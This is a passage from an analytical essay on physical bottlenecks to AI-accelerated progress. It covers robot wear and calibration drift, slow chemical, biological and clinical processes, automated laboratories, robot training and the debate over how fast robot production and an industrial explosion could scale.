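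Overheating is mostly a limit of present technology. Better cooling would help, and so would brakes that lock a joint while it holds a load. Superconducting windings would have almost no resistance, but they need refrigeration equipment that a robot can hardly carry.

Over time, a robot's body also stops matching the settings its software was trained with. Gripper pads wear down, and a knock can shift a camera. A shoulder sensor that is off by one degree misplaces a hand 70 centimetres away by 12 millimetres, enough to miss the handle of a cup.

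*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) measured how badly changes to a robot's set-up affect vision-language-action models in simulation. The researchers altered one feature at a time and kept the tasks the same. *SEAR* (2026) lists these features, including the position and optics of the cameras, the calibration between camera and arm, the strength and rate of the controller's corrections, the height of the table and the shape of the gripper pads. Across eight models, 93.2 per cent of attempts succeeded with the normal set-up, 76.7 per cent with medium changes and 50.9 per cent with the largest.

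Wear alone would probably reduce performance less than these changes did. Moving the cameras reduced the models' performance most, and a new table height comes from installation rather than wear. The researchers also chose how large the changes were. Still, training models to cope with visual changes did not protect them from errors in calibration or timing, which real robots develop as they age.

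Small errors in the joints can be even worse for precise work. In *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave real robot arms deliberate faults and had them do four delicate tasks, such as capping a marker pen. One type of fault, which made each joint move to a slightly wrong angle, reduced the average success rate from 88.8 to 7.5 per cent, even though the robots had up to six attempts each time.

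The second type shifted the joint sensor readings by the same amount as the movement, as happens when a worn sensor loses its zero point. The readings therefore looked normal, and only the cameras could reveal the error. Success fell to 5 per cent.

The researchers then trained a second, small network to identify the fault from a recording of the robot's failed attempts and adjust its movements. With up to six attempts to learn from, it recovered 80 per cent of the lost performance for the first fault and 84 per cent for the second. This drift is a present limit, but software can correct much of it without repairs. However, the test used the same two types of fault as the training, and each fault stayed constant throughout. A loose gear that slips unpredictably would be harder to correct. The robot also has to fail before it can learn, which is acceptable when it is handling a marker pen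 but not when it is carrying a full cup.

### Wear

Software can correct for a worn joint but cannot replace the lost material. When two surfaces rub together, the volume they lose is roughly proportional to the force between them times the distance they slide. A body that makes every movement ten times faster slides its joints ten times as far in an hour. Its inertial forces are also a hundred times larger, and if these make up most of the load on the joints, wear per hour increases a thousandfold.

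Repeated stress can crack metal. A joint that can make ten million movements before it fails would last 116 days at one movement a second and 12 days at ten a second, or less if the faster movements strain it more.

Lubricants, harder materials and magnetic bearings that keep surfaces apart can greatly reduce wear. Muscle and bone repair themselves, so a self-repairing body is physically possible. Robots in 2026 need someone to replace their worn parts, and the work stops during the repair unless another robot takes over.

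## Processes that thinking cannot hurry

Many tasks involve waiting for processes that a stronger motor or a faster processor does not speed up, such as glue setting, bacteria multiplying or patients recovering. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would experience four weeks of waiting as 767 years. It could plan the next hundred experiments in that time, but without knowing the result of the current one.

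### Chemistry, cells and patients

The rate k of a chemical reaction depends on the temperature T and on an energy barrier E that the molecules have to overcome:

k = A e^(−E/RT)

A is a constant for each reaction, and R is 8.3 joules per mole per kelvin. With an energy barrier of 50 kilojoules per mole, warming the mixture from 25 to 35 °C nearly doubles the rate. A catalyst that lowers the barrier by 5.7 kilojoules per mole makes the reaction ten times faster at room temperature. Reaction times are therefore often only a present limit, because a cleverer chemist might find better catalysts.

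Molecules also have to meet before they can react. In still water, a small molecule takes about x²/2D seconds to drift a distance x, where D is around 10⁻⁹ square metres a second. This comes to half a millisecond for a micrometre, eight minutes for a millimetre and 14 hours for a centimetre. Stirring removes most of the delay in a flask but does nothing inside a gel or a solid. Molecules meet sooner in smaller samples, which is one reason automated laboratories work with tiny droplets.

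Concrete hardens as cement reacts with water. It gains roughly two-thirds of its standard strength in the first week, and engineers usually test it after 28 days. Factories that cast concrete parts use steam to make them hard enough to lift within a day. But concrete that gets hotter than about 70 °C while it cures can form crystals that crack it, sometimes years later. A builder who invents a faster method may have to wait years to learn whether it is safe.

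Living cells take time to multiply, and growing a billion from one takes 30 doublings. Niko McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* gives doubling times for several kinds of cell.

| Cell | Time to double | Time from one cell to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium | 9.4 minutes | 4.7 hours |
| *E. coli*, the usual laboratory bacterium | 20 minutes | 10 hours |
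| Human cell | About a day | About a month |

McCarty suggests switching to faster bacteria, or breeding *E. coli* with a smaller genome that takes less time to copy. But bacteria have limited room to get faster. A ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, contains about 7,500 amino acids and can join about 20 a second. It needs about six minutes just to build the proteins for another ribosome, and *Vibrio* already divides in less than twice that time.

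Ageing is slower still, since a laboratory mouse lives two or three years and a person may live eighty. Researchers can save time by measuring an early sign of the outcome, but the sign may not predict it reliably. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting fewer deaths. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, the death rate was more than twice as high among patients who took the drugs. Researchers therefore have to check an early sign against the slow outcome at least once before relying on it.

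### Steps in sequence and steps in parallel

Suppose a researcher wants to find the lowest of 1,000 possible doses that kills a bacterium, and each test takes a night. Running one test at a time, she can halve the range each night and finish in ten nights. She can finish sooner by testing several doses each night.

| Nights | Dishes each night | Dishes in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
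| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 1 | 999 | 999 |

She can exchange dishes for time because she knows all the possible doses in advance. Even with unlimited dishes, the search takes one night.

Other steps must happen in order because each uses the product of the last. A mouse generation takes about ten weeks, so an experiment that needs five generations takes about a year, however many mice the laboratory keeps. In general, k sequential steps that each take time τ need at least kτ. A faster mind can shorten the sequence only by finding a way to skip steps or speed them up.

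Clinical trials involve both kinds of wait. If a trial counts heart attacks, ten times as many patients will have about ten times as many heart attacks a year, so the result comes sooner. But if a drug damages the liver only after three years of use, a one-year trial will not reveal the damage, even with a million patients.

### A ten-year drug programme

The table describes an imaginary drug programme in which one molecule fails and a second succeeds. The durations are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

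| Step | Thinking and paperwork (years) | Laboratory work and waiting (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Find a target in the body and a first molecule | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Test the molecule in animals | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Run early trials in people, which fail | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Design a second molecule and test it in animals | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Run early trials of the second molecule, which succeed | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Run a large trial | 0.2 | 2.3 |
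| Wait for the regulator to review the results | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3.0** | **7.0** |

Thinking takes 30 per cent of the time, so p in Amdahl's law is 0.3. The table assumes that the regulator's thinking speeds up too. If all thinking becomes ten times faster, the programme takes 7.3 years. If thinking becomes infinitely fast, it takes 7.0 years, so almost all of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase.

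Better thinking can do more than faster thinking. If the team picks the right molecule at the start, it avoids the failed trials and the redesign, which saves another 2 years of fixed time. Doing more work in parallel then shortens what is left. For example, the team might run its early laboratory tests side by side and finish them in 0.4 years instead of 1.0. If finding patients took 1.3 years of the large trial, using thirteen times as many hospitals would cut that to 0.1 years, but the last patient would still need a year of follow-up.

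| Change, added to those above it | Duration | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 1 |
| Infinitely fast thinking | 7.0 years | 1.4 |
| No failed molecule | 5.0 years | 2.0 |
| More tests and hospitals in parallel | 3.2 years | 3.1 |

Assuming only one failure is optimistic. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* puts the success rate of drugs that enter trials at about 10 per cent, and points out that raising this rate is a separate problem from running each trial faster. A company could test many molecules at once, but at a 10 per cent success rate it would need 22 to have a 90 per cent chance that at least one works, if their chances are independent. At 50 per cent, it would need four. Better prediction of which drugs will work therefore makes parallel testing much cheaper and exposes fewer patients to drugs that fail.

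Stronger drugs also make trials smaller. For the usual statistical standards, the number of patients in each of two groups is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the recovery rates without and with the drug. Detecting an improvement from 50 to 60 per cent takes about 385 patients in each group. An improvement from 50 to 90 per cent takes 17, although a regulator would want more in order to check for side effects.

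In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. He contrasts them with the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which regulators approved in nine months. The Pfizer vaccine had a large effect on a common disease. Of the first 170 infections in its main trial, 162 were in the placebo group.

The main trial alone needed nearly four months to record those infections, so approval in about two months, which Amodei thinks was possible, would have meant accepting weaker evidence or deliberately infecting volunteers. His broader estimate, that delays could fall to about a year per drug, is plausible for infections and other conditions that respond to treatment within weeks. Meeting it for a drug that slows ageing would require an early sign that the drug works, one that researchers had already shown to be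 reliable.

### The dispute over thinking and experiment

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, and says that "not much" would happen the next day. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age by reading everything written about them, because the necessary data does not exist yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A simulated cell could run faster than a real one, but researchers would have to check it against real cells, which takes calendar time.

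Kelly's argument works against the idea of an overnight transformation. To show that progress stays slow for decades, he must also assume that slow experiments have no fast substitutes, and this premise is weaker. He says that a cell's metabolism cannot be sped up, but biologists can choose cells with faster metabolisms or, for some purposes, use extracts that contain no living cells.

He also mocks a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding in a few hours. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, has since learned to predict the shapes of many proteins in minutes. It could replace new experiments only because it had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about fifty years.

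Amodei accepts much of what Kelly says about delay. He lists five limits on what more intelligence can achieve. Cells, hardware and people can respond only so fast. Data may be missing, as in particle physics. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws and ethics rule out some actions, and physics rules out others, such as sending a signal faster than light. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells.

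Amodei guesses that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. This is compatible with the drug example, where each programme became only about three times faster, because he is estimating how many discoveries arrive per year, while the example measures how long each one takes. A thousand programmes that run side by side for 3.2 years produce nothing in the first year and a thousand results at the end. This is also why he is open to a thousand years of progress in ten, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. Both imply a hundredfold acceleration, but the second leaves too little time for experiments that have to follow one another.

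His estimate holds only if most important discoveries are independent and depend more on talent than on slow experiments. He cites the gene-editing method CRISPR, which biologists took about 25 years to develop from a bacterial system known since the 1980s. Part of that delay was probably a failure to see the possibility, but biologists also spent part of it on experiments to find out what the system does in bacteria, so slow thinking does not explain the whole delay.

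Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected that Amodei's essay describes minds only somewhat better than the best humans. One argued that humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold compared with working through people. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if human handling takes up at least 90 per cent of an experiment's duration. Handling may take up that much of the time when mixing chemicals, but not when growing human cells for a month.

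Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main limits lie outside the laboratory. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* separate the invention of a method from its development into products and their spread through society. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their view that AI has its effects when people deploy it, and that many limits on its power lie outside it, so self-improvement cannot remove them. Self-driving cars show one such limit. Ajeya Cotra summarises the argument in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, saying that developers have to wait while a system encounters failures in real use, and that people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

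This view assumes that AI systems must learn much of what matters from use, and that society will restrict how fast they can do so. The second assumption is a forecast of how people will behave. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that many limits should stay external, which makes those limits partly a policy choice. A government or company that accepted more accidents could move faster without violating any physical law.

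### How little evidence a strong mind might need

Eliezer Yudkowsky takes nearly the opposite position in his essay *That Alien Message* (2008). He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He reasons that people waste most of the information they receive. Choosing among a million equally likely theories takes only about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million, and a single image contains millions of bits.

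The calculation treats every bit as if it helped to distinguish the theories. For an apple that falls one metre, the predictions of general relativity and Newton's theory differ by about a nanometre, far less than a webcam can detect. A powerful mind might invent general relativity from those frames, but it could not confirm the theory with them. Similarly, drug researchers can often think of many ways a molecule might harm the liver, but need an experiment to find out which of them happens.

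Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more practical case in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that fast minds would sometimes have to wait, just as getting to the shops faster does not shorten the time spent choosing groceries.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that thinking reduces the need for experiments. A fast mind could find the answer in old data, replace a slow test with a quicker one, or run many unreliable tests in parallel and combine the results. It could also skip the tests by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. They cite the Human Genome Project, in which researchers used improved methods to map most of the genome in the final two years and finished two years early, though the whole project still took 13 years.

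The main historical example in *If Anyone Builds It* is Einstein's general relativity. The book says that the theory was not tested on new data for eight years, until the eclipse of 1919, but that careful thinkers already knew it was right because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The eight years run from 1911, when Einstein predicted only half the correct bending of starlight. He corrected the figure in 1915 by improving the theory, without waiting for an eclipse. The correction supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but the earlier error shows that a brilliant thinker's untested prediction can be wrong by a factor of two.

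The evidence from Mercury also took a long time to collect. Astronomers had been recording the planet's passages across the Sun since the 17th century, so Einstein could use their observations without waiting. Researchers testing a molecule that no person has ever taken have no such records and must wait for the evidence.

So Yudkowsky's side is right only if existing records contain the answer or people have overlooked a fast test. In many biological cases, the records don't contain the answer. McCarty writes that biologists usually cannot predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it, and that hundreds of *E. coli*'s own genes have unknown functions. A stronger mind would predict more of these results, but nobody knows how many. Sandberg (2018) warns that fast decisions may be worse when they rest on little data. A mind that skips a safety test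 because it feels sure cannot discover its mistake before someone is hurt.

Mathematics is close to the other extreme. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that thinking and routine mathematical labour make up about 90 per cent of the bottleneck in mathematics, and that AI could speed up the field tenfold. Amdahl's law gives the same factor if that 90 per cent is reduced to almost no time. The gain could be much larger if checking proofs by computer removes most of the remaining 10 per cent.

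### Laboratories run by AI

Automated laboratories provide some direct evidence on how much of an experiment is handling and how much is waiting. In 2025, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a system that makes tiny semiconductor crystals in a stream of liquid. Older systems set the ingredients, waited up to an hour for the reaction to finish and then took one measurement. The new one changed the ingredients continuously and measured the stream as often as every half second, collecting at least ten times as much data in the same time. The liquid still reacted at its usual rate, but the instruments now took measurements during the reaction.

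The same year, a group led by Ju Li at MIT reported on CRESt, a broader system that used earlier results and the scientific literature to choose recipes for fuel-cell catalysts. Robots then made and tested the catalysts. In three months, CRESt explored more than 900 chemical mixtures and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests, about 39 a day. The best catalyst delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. People still did most of the troubleshooting, and the tests did not show how long the catalyst would last in a vehicle, where a fuel cell has to run for thousands of hours.

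In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model designed mixtures for making a protein with cell extracts, which avoids waiting for cells to grow. Robots ran the reactions and returned the results to the model. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of producing the protein fell to 40 per cent below that of the previous best method. People still handled the reagents and improved the protocols.

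At one stage, three rounds took about two months, or nearly three weeks each. Such reactions usually run for hours, so most of that time probably went on preparation, deliveries and repairs, which better organisation could shorten. The average round tested 6,000 mixtures, far more than a person could prepare by hand. Automation therefore increased the number of tests much more than it shortened each round. The experiment used one protein and one type of cell extract, so the gain may not carry over to others.

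These systems tried to increase a quantity that a machine could measure quickly. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* notes the same restriction in directed evolution, which repeatedly mutates a protein and keeps the best versions. The method works when researchers can define the goal as a measurement and the range of possibilities is small enough to search. The effect of a depression treatment or the safety of a bridge is much harder to measure quickly.

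Faults can also use up the time that automation saves. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project was failing because a chemical from a rubber gasket was leaking into the cell cultures. Rodriques argues that a robot would have to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that should not be there to catch this. That takes broad knowledge combined with good senses and hands. An embodied general intelligence would have this combination by definition, but today's laboratory robots mostly lack it.

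### How robots get practice

Robots face the same division between serial and parallel work when they learn to move. DROID (2024) is a widely used collection of recordings in which people guide robot arms through household and office tasks. Fifty collectors took twelve months to record 350 hours. That is seven hours per person, so the movements took very little of the year. The teams also had to set up robots, carry them to hundreds of scenes and put objects back between attempts. Fifty robots recording without a break could produce 350 hours in one working day, but with far less variety.

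Simulation avoids most of this handling. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes* (2021), Nikita Rudin and colleagues spent about twenty minutes on one graphics chip training a simulated four-legged robot to cross uneven ground, and the trained controller then worked on the real robot. Based on their settings, each simulated copy walked for about 12 minutes of simulated time, so the simulation ran slower than real time. The speed came entirely from running 4,096 copies at once, which together walked for about 34 days.

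Real robots can sometimes learn as quickly. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), Laura Smith and colleagues used a learning method that needed less experience, and a single four-legged robot learned to walk from scratch in about twenty minutes without a simulator. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view that a better learner needs less experience. But the robot learned a simpler skill than Rudin's, and its mistakes did little harm because it was small and could fall safely.

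Some things are easy to simulate. A rigid body needs only six numbers to describe its position and orientation, and Newton's laws give its motion once its mass and the forces are known. A four-legged robot with 12 joints needs 18. Its feet touch the ground briefly, and its controller corrects small errors at the next step. Engineers also train it with many values of friction, weight and delay, in a range that is likely to include the real ones.

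Contact is harder because a tiny change can decide whether an object sticks or slides. A hand turning a key depends on such contacts throughout the movement, and on friction that nobody has measured. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. That is roughly 140,000 times as much practice as the walking robot had, although the learning methods differed. For the hardest scrambles, the real hand succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time.

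A simulator needs thousands of points to describe a piece of cloth, compared with six numbers for the position and orientation of a rigid object, and a slight difference in stiffness can make the cloth fold the other way. Halving the grid spacing in a three-dimensional fluid simulation gives eight times as many cells and usually requires twice as many time steps, so the work grows sixteenfold. With enough computing power, a simulator can still model soft materials closely, so these are not hard limits on simulation. But someone has to measure the material first, and the calculation may take longer than a physical trial.

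Newer tools reduce some of these difficulties. Newton, a simulator that NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research announced in 2025, runs on graphics chips and can simulate rigid robots together with cloth and other soft objects. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes world-action models, which learn from video how scenes change and use this to choose a robot's movements. Such a model can learn how a towel falls without equations for cloth, but video does not show how hard a hand is gripping. Developers also record people working with their hands, which yields far more data than guiding robots does, and they use text and images from the web.

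General knowledge can replace some practice. In an early evaluation that *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites, GPT-6 Astra did better than trained movement policies on many robot benchmarks without extra training for the tasks. Grid Robotics cautions that such results are hard to compare because tests differ in how much task knowledge the model receives and how many actions it may take. In Grid Robotics' design, Astra would also use learned skills, such as grasping, that a robot had to practise first.

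Most of that practice can run in parallel. If folding a shirt takes two minutes, 10,000 attempts take one robot about two weeks and a hundred robots less than three and a half hours, not counting the time to unfold the shirts. Parallel practice helps much less when results take a long time to appear. A robot learning to paint window frames can see a drip at once, but it has to wait a winter or two to see which frames peel.

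## How fast bodies can be built compared with copying software

A hundred robots can practise folding shirts a hundred times as fast as one, but first someone has to build the other 99. Copying their software takes almost no time. A large model might take up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and a link that carries 100 gigabits a second delivers it in

8 × 10¹² / 10¹¹ = 80 s

Every computer that receives the model can pass it on, so the number of copies can double every 80 seconds and reach a million in 27 minutes. A robot's body takes far longer because it needs metal, motors, batteries and chips, the energy to make them, a factory to assemble them and a lorry to deliver the finished body.

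The million copies can run only if enough computers are idle. If each copy needs eight chips and each chip draws a kilowatt, the million copies need eight million chips and eight gigawatts of power. A company that already owns this hardware can load the copies onto it in half an hour. After that, the number of copies can grow only as fast as people can build more chips and power stations.

### Doubling times

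A quantity that doubles every T grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in time t. A million-fold increase takes about 20 doublings (log₂(10⁶) ≈ 19.9), which is about 20 years at one doubling a year or 20 months at one a month.

The robot figures in the table come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI. The fly and rat figures follow Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025).

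| What doubles | Time to double | Time for a million-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of a model, with idle computers | 80 s | 27 minutes |
| *E. coli* with plenty of food | 20 minutes | 7 hours |
| Fruit flies | About 2 days | 6 weeks |
| Rats in good conditions | 6 weeks | 2.3 years |
| Yearly output of humanoid robots, 2022–2025 | 6 months | 10 years |
| Yearly output of robot arms, 2022–2025 | 8 years | 160 years |

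Denain and Rivière doubt that the trend for humanoids will last. It starts from a base of only about 16,000 robots in 2025, and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

Counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 differ widely. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. The head of a Chinese industry body claimed over 40,000 for China alone, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Counterpoint later counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing its nine-month total above 38,000, according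 to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

Smart Analytics Global's figures imply that shipments double about every six months. Comparing Counterpoint's third quarter with the average quarter of the first half gives a doubling time of about eight months.

A single maker can grow quite differently. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026) reports that AgiBot, the largest maker, completed its 15,000th robot on 28 June, less than three months after its 10,000th. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts the total at 20,000 by September. AgiBot's total doubled in about six months, but it made roughly 5,000 robots a quarter throughout.

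Few of these machines could have helped to build others. In Counterpoint Research's count for the first half of the year, more than 60 per cent of humanoids went to entertainment, research and training-data collection, and only 13 per cent went to manufacturing.

Tesla announced in October 2026 that it had started early production of its Optimus robot on a line in California. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reports that the line could make a million robots a year and that Elon Musk expects to need "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. Tesla was making several hundred a week in September, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports a target of 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. Reaching that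 target would take five or six doublings in 15 months, about twice the pace of the industry overall.

Gearboxes may run short first. The typical humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list uses six planetary gearboxes and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal gearboxes a year, enough for only 500,000 humanoids even if robot makers bought them all. A million Optimus robots built to the same list would need twice the world's annual output of both types.

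Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. In the wartime cases they find most comparable, sudden demand multiplied yearly growth factors by 1.4 to 2.2. Even so, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Leaving aside robots that build robots, they conclude that makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

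### The argument for an industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Forethought expects it to start after AI has automated mental work, because written records of mental tasks are plentiful and data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Forethought also expects growth to be slower at first than in software, because a developer that has just trained a powerful model can run millions of copies on existing hardware, while building millions of humanoids would take years even with a perfect design.

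In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phone cameras and giving advice. Forethought estimates that this would double the output of each worker, that better organisation would triple the output of firms, and that people who lose office jobs would double the manual workforce. Together, these would multiply output roughly tenfold. That estimate looks high because the gains probably overlap, since some firms produce more partly because they have good workers.

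In the second stage, robots replace the workers and can build more of themselves. Forethought estimates the doubling time in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it.

One estimate is that US manufacturers could double their stock of buildings and machines in about two years if all the value they added took the form of new buildings and machines. In 2022, that added value was about 48 per cent of the value of the existing stock. Running factories day and night under better control could shorten the doubling time to a year or less.

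The other estimate starts from wages. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000 a year, so at a cost of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years, because the robots' earnings would also have to cover new factories and the expense of building them quickly. It then shortens the estimate to about a year to account for cheap AI labour in design and management.

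Prices are a weak guide here. A robot could not keep earning $240,000 a year once millions of others competed for the same work. The wage estimate also assumes a robot as good as the best workers, but the Physical Intelligence robot that did household chores took several times as long as a person.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, relies less on wages. He uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and a method by the mathematician John von Neumann for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. With a single industry, the method reduces to

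g = (1 − a)/b

where a is the share of output that goes on materials and repairs, and b is the value of the capital in years of output. If a is 0.3 and b is one year, g is 0.7 a year and output doubles in ln 2/0.7, or about one year. Binder's full calculation gives about the same, and well under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months.

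In Binder's model, the whole economy would still take several years to double for the first time, because it starts with few robots and few machine tools to make them. Electricity supply would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

Binder's result is the better evidence for a doubling time of one or two years, because the tables cover the whole chain of suppliers. But it shows only how fast an automated economy could grow if AI could do the work of people, and he writes that current systems are not close to this.

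Growth could also speed up as makers learn to build robots more cheaply. Forethought estimates from other industries' experience that the number of robots will double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first three last a year each, then the next three last six months each, the three after that last three months each, and so on. Twenty doublings then take 5.9 years instead of 20, and the last ones take less than six days each. The total stays under six years however many doublings there are, so some limit must stop the acceleration before then.

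### Solar panels, bacteria and flies

In Forethought's third stage, very small machines do the building. Because fruit fly populations double in days and rat populations in weeks, Forethought estimates that robot populations could double in days or weeks at the fastest.

If manufacturing energy were the only limit, some machines could multiply almost that fast, but present solar panels could not. A silicon panel takes roughly a year to generate as much energy as was used to make it, or less in a desert. If all the power from panels went into making more of them, their number would double in ln 2 times that period, or about eight months. Making and installing panels also requires quartz, furnaces and installers, so the real doubling time must be longer.

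Bacteria and flies get much of their food ready-made. *E. coli* in a flask, for example, lives on sugar that a plant produced. Duckweed is a fairer comparison because it builds itself from sunlight, air and dissolved minerals. Some species double in under two days, so physics allows rapid copying from raw materials. But duckweed consists mostly of water and carbon compounds that form at ordinary temperatures, while a motor contains steel, copper and magnets made in furnaces. No organism makes anything like a computer chip.

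A LessWrong commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* suggested a way around this. Small creatures would multiply as fast as flies, merge into large biological robots through something like metamorphosis, and then build ordinary mines and factories. Nobody has shown that the merging is possible.

A short doubling time does not guarantee a large total. If a single *E. coli* cell and its descendants kept doubling every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in under two days, but they run out of food long before then.

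### Machines that copy themselves

Von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying machines in the late 1940s. A machine that contained a complete plan of itself would seem to need a plan that included a copy of the plan, which would include another copy, and so on forever. He avoided this by using the plan twice. One part of the machine follows the plan to build a new machine, and another part copies the plan without interpreting it and puts the copy in the new machine.

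Later proposals accounted for materials and energy. In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore described artificial plants that would live on the shore, take minerals from sea water and multiply until people harvested them. A 1980 NASA study proposed a 100-tonne factory on the Moon that would copy itself in a year. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecular machines that copied themselves in about 15 minutes.

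The NASA planners expected to send a few per cent of each copy, such as electronics, from Earth. At 4 per cent, each new 100-tonne factory needs four tonnes of imports, and a million factories need four million tonnes. A system that makes nearly all its own parts can therefore grow only as fast as someone supplies the rest.

No machine has yet copied itself from raw materials. The RepRap, a 3D printer from 2008, made about half of its own parts, not counting screws, and people assembled them. In September 2026, the Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant designed to make 10,000 robots a year and described it as robots building robots. Free Press Journal's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* reports that the humanoids there load, stack and carry materials, while robotic arms and other equipment are used in assembly. NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes* (2026)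 quotes UBTECH's vice president Pang Jianxin as saying that making the complex parts in quantity would be extremely difficult without China's suppliers.

### Factories, mines, parts and permits

Construction delays slow growth even when money is plentiful. Suppose machines produce new machines at a rate g, but each new factory opens only after a delay L. The machines that existed at the start of construction determine what opens at the end, so the growth rate r satisfies

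r = g e^(−rL)

If output would double every year with no construction delay, a nine-month delay would stretch the doubling time to 17 months. Machines ten times as productive would cut that to 4.6 months, so growth would be less than four times as fast. Quicker building would help more. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took only eight months from groundbreaking to trial production.

New mines take longer, often more than ten years from discovery to first ore. Binder replies that mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even much more expensive ore would barely slow growth. This addresses higher prices but not delays, because a factory cannot make motors until it has copper. Existing mines can expand sooner, though, and better planning might shorten the part of the ten years spent on getting permits and raising money.

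Specialised parts already cause delays. In *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, 易 (2026) reports that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that Musk says the weakest link in the supply chain determines its output. The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* lists the hands and the automated production equipment among Tesla's problems. Denain and Rivière expect a shortage of gearboxes to be temporary, because gearboxes need only micrometre precision and can be made without clean rooms. They think strong demand could raise gearbox output 10 to 30 times by 2030. Chip production would be harder to expand as quickly because chips need nanometre precision.

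Some tasks may resist automation. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people whose tasks were automated could move to the tasks that weren't. This applies Amdahl's law to a whole economy. The calculation assumes that people can retrain and relocate fast enough, and Binder expects AI to take over the last tasks before production has grown that much.

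Governments could refuse permits, which is a political limit rather than a physical one. Binder thinks a lasting ban is unlikely because factories would move to the nearest state that allowed them and make it rich. A ban by every government is still physically possible. Davidson and MacAskill suggest in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion.

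### How far energy reaches

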